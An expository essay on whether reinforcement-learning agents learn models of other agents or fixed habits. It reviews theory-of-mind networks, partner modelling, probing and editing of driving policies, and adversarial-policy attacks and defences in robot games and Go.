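The box game shows why reading an agent's internal state isn't enough to tell a learned opponent model from a fixed habit. The alternator remembers only its own last choice. In ordinary play the foe always fills the other box, so an evaluator could predict the foe's next placement perfectly from the alternator's memory, even though that memory records nothing about the foe.

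An evaluator could tell the tracker from the alternator by editing their memories. If the evaluator sets the tracker's stored estimate to 0.9, with *w* at 0.8, the tracker should open right three times in a row. No edit to the alternator's memory can make the alternator do that.

### A network trained to predict others

Research on trained networks began with an easier case, in which the network only had to make predictions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents in 11 × 11 gridworlds would do, based on their observed behaviour. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the human ability to represent what others want, believe and intend. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises its current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the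 object it will take and the cells it will visit.

In one experiment, the watched agents were neural networks of three types: blind, able to see nearby cells but without memory, and equipped with both sight and memory. Researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others trained from different random seeds. Without any labels, it inferred an agent's type from its past episodes. It predicted, for example, that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and then turn. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one following walls by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule.

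The held-out agents in this experiment were new individuals of familiar types. In a simpler experiment with agents that acted at random, ToMnet predicted new agents better when they came from the population it had trained on. Success with held-out agents therefore depends on how the evaluator chose them, and the same is true of the unfamiliar bots in Melting Pot.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also used a forced history. They adapted the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which an observer sees someone put an object down and then sees that it is moved while that person isn't looking. An observer who understands false beliefs expects the person to look in the old place. In the gridworld version, the researchers forced an agent to walk away from its favourite object towards a subgoal. When the agent reached the subgoal, they sometimes swapped the objects, either within its view or outside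 it.

An observer that always predicts that agents will walk to their favourite object's current location would be wrong when the agent hadn't seen the swap. The researchers report that ToMnet passes this test, which is good evidence that a network can learn to predict behaviour based on false beliefs. But ToMnet saw the whole grid, took no actions, and was trained to predict what the agents did next, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that learns only from reward will form a model that can do this.

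### Partner models without training to predict

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied that question in Overcooked in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Their agent was rewarded for delivering soups, with some extra reward for intermediate steps early in training. Its network had a memory but no part devoted to its partner. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent could use an extra action to choose its partner's job. The best choice depended on the partner's speeds, which the agent could learn only during the episode.

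Agents trained with varied partners did better with new combinations of speeds than agents that trained with one partner or had no memory. They also tended to give each partner the job it was faster at. Two of the five speed settings in the tests had also occurred in training, so some test partners may not have been entirely new.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner to the job it did better. Half of the training episodes had included a switch at some point, so the agent had been able to practise adapting to a new partner.

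To look for a partner model inside the network, researchers trained linear probes to predict the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. At the start of an episode, the probes were no more accurate than one given random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner. They were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them, and much less accurate for agents that had met the same variety but couldn't direct anyone.

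This difference is more informative than the accuracy itself. A partner's speed affects much of what happens in the kitchen, so it will probably leave some trace in the memory of any network that observes the game. The probes could even read speeds from agents that had trained with only one partner, and did so more accurately than from agents that couldn't direct their varied partners. Training with a single partner doesn't reward an agent for telling partners apart, so part of what the probes found is probably a by-product of observation. A comparison with an untrained network of the same design would show how large that part is.

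In another experiment, it was much harder for agents to observe their partners because they could sense only their own position, direction and cell. The partners varied in how often they acted at random. Agents that had trained with varied partners still delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

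Mon-Williams and colleagues read the agent's memory but didn't edit it, so their results don't exclude a fixed habit. An agent might give fairly good instructions by a version of win-stay, lose-shift, leaving the partner on its current job while soups keep coming and changing the job when they slow down. This habit would suit many new partners and recover from a switch, and a probe might still find the partner's speed in the agent's memory. The study does make a partner model the more likely explanation, because the agents' memories held more about their partners when the agents could act on that information.

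Researchers have run similar probes on much larger networks. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that linear probes can read other parties' beliefs from individual attention heads in multimodal language models, which take in images or video as well as text. The paper then uses the directions the probes found to intervene on the models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) uses the same two steps to define what it means for a network to have a model of the world. It allows only simple probes, so that a probe can't compute the information itself, and uses interventions to check whether a representation affects the output.

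### Editing the prediction

The most direct recent evidence of this kind comes from driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a policy trained to imitate recorded drivers, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. The researchers trained probes to read where nearby cars would be one to four seconds later, on an 8 × 8 grid around the model's own car. They then subtracted the score of a probe that read the raw input, to measure how much easier the network had made this information to read.

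Next, they edited an early layer's representation of one nearby car by adding the direction that a probe associated with a chosen future position. A second probe read the model's plan for its own car from a later layer. Some edits moved the other car's predicted position into the model's path, and others corrected a mistaken prediction. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART.

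These results are evidence that predictions about other cars influence the plan. They don't establish that the car would have driven differently, because the outcome was the second probe's reading rather than a new simulator run. For the reinforcement-learning policy, only five of the 58 cases involved correcting a mistake.

The counts would also mean more next to the success rate of random edits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes that comparison for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, although it concerns the agent's own plans and not a model of anyone else. The researchers edited the agent's internal state to make it form and carry out particular plans, using directions from either trained or randomly initialised probes:

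| Intervention | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| Plans for a box's route | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random directions succeeded in about a third of attempts to change the agent's route, so a success rate is hard to interpret without this baseline. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for further comparisons with edits that change nothing and edits aimed at the wrong target. It also requires an edit to leave unrelated information intact and to produce the intended sequence of later states, not just change one reading.

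*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in a repeated game, an edit that changes one action also changes the history on which both players base their later decisions. For example, if an edit makes the tracker open the wrong box once, the foe's estimate shifts too. The evaluator therefore has to let the rest of the game play out after the edit instead of comparing single moves.

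Jeon and colleagues also tested the driving policies with all the other cars removed. The policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier. The researchers suspect that the policies partly relied on the presence of other cars, because the training data mostly contains roads with several vehicles. The decline was smaller for policies trained on more data.

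In episodes that ended in a collision, the probes found a strong signal about the nearby area only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The same network can apparently contain predictions that guide its plans and also depend on other cars in a way unrelated to predicting them. If so, the question of model or habit applies separately to each part of an agent's behaviour, and the answers may differ.

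### Opponents trained to break the agent

Held-out opponents may fail to expose an agent's weak point. A tougher test is to train an opponent solely to beat that agent.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million steps, and a normal blocker beat it in 47% of games. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of games while lying on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so facing an unusual opponent wasn't enough to make the runner lose.

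The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's information about the blocker's position at a typical starting value. This raised a normal blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%, but against the attacker, the blinded runner won 99% of games.

An evaluator who had tested the runner only against the normal blocker would have concluded that it makes good use of what it sees of its opponent, and might have inferred that it models the blocker. But a runner that predicted the attacker correctly would have expected a robot lying on the floor to be easy to pass. Gleave and colleagues note that extra information never lowers the expected performance of an ideal Bayesian agent. Responding to its opponent helped the runner against normal blockers but hurt it against the attacker. A habit tied to the opponent's posture would explain this, although a model learned only from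 normal blockers might fail in the same way.

Training the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's wins from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, with the normal blocker winning 57% of games, compared with 48% before. However, when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. The new attackers won by tripping the runner. The researchers take this as a sign that retraining does protect against attacks that rely on confusion.

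Later results in the board game Go make that protection look weaker. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that win over 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, even when KataGo searches far enough ahead to be superhuman. The attackers plan by querying KataGo's own network for its likely replies, so they model KataGo very well but no other opponent, and they lose to human amateurs. They resemble the tracker, which beats the foe every time but finds nothing with a friend.

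Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one of them, KataGo's developers had added positions from the known attack to its training, and the defended program never lost to the original attacker. After further training against the defended program, that attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy.

The researchers also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of its games. This attack worked less well when the defender searched further ahead. The third defence, a different network design, also failed.

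Most of the reliable attacks exploited the same weakness, a ring-shaped group of stones that the program fails to protect. The differences between these attacks look minor to people, who can easily learn to defend against all of them. The defended programs, however, had to learn each variation separately. An evaluator would expect this from an agent that had memorised answers to particular attacks instead of learning why they work.

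*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) also tested a defence called PATROL, which did better. It held up in a zero-sum game with one victim and one attacker, when the defender already knew about the attacker. Its design assumes that setting, so it offers little help in the multi-party worlds the paper focuses on.

### Is a good enough habit a model?

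It may seem pointless to deny that a habit is a model if it passes every test. Rabinowitz and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that the measure of our understanding of other people is how well it helps us predict and plan, not how closely it matches the mechanism in their heads. By that standard, a complicated set of habits that produced the right response to every opponent would count as understanding them.

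The usual reply is that no evaluator runs every test, and a habit and a model that agree on every test so far can still disagree on the next one. Suppose the tracker is replaced with a table that lists a choice for every possible sequence of the player's last ten choices. The table has 2^10, or 1,024, entries, and if they are filled in suitably, it passes the test with *w* at 0.8 and ten forced choices of left. After the player has opened right three times, its last ten choices are seven lefts followed by three rights, and the correct entry is left.

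With fourteen forced choices instead of ten, the last ten choices at that point are the same, so the table again opens left. But the foe's estimate is now 0.501 instead of 0.485, so the foe fills the right box once more and the table loses. Changing the table's entry for those ten choices would make it fail the ten-choice test instead. A longer table fails on other histories, and each extra round of memory doubles its size. The tracker gets all of these histories right with one stored number and one line of arithmetic.

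The objection succeeds where no unseen case exists. If *w* is 0.5 or less, the alternator and the tracker respond identically to every history, so an evaluator who cares only about play against that foe has no reason to distinguish them. The tracker is easier to adapt to another foe. If the foe started to keep 80% of its estimate, a designer could correct the tracker by changing one number, while the alternator has no such number. Until the designer did so, the tracker would lose the same rounds as the alternator.
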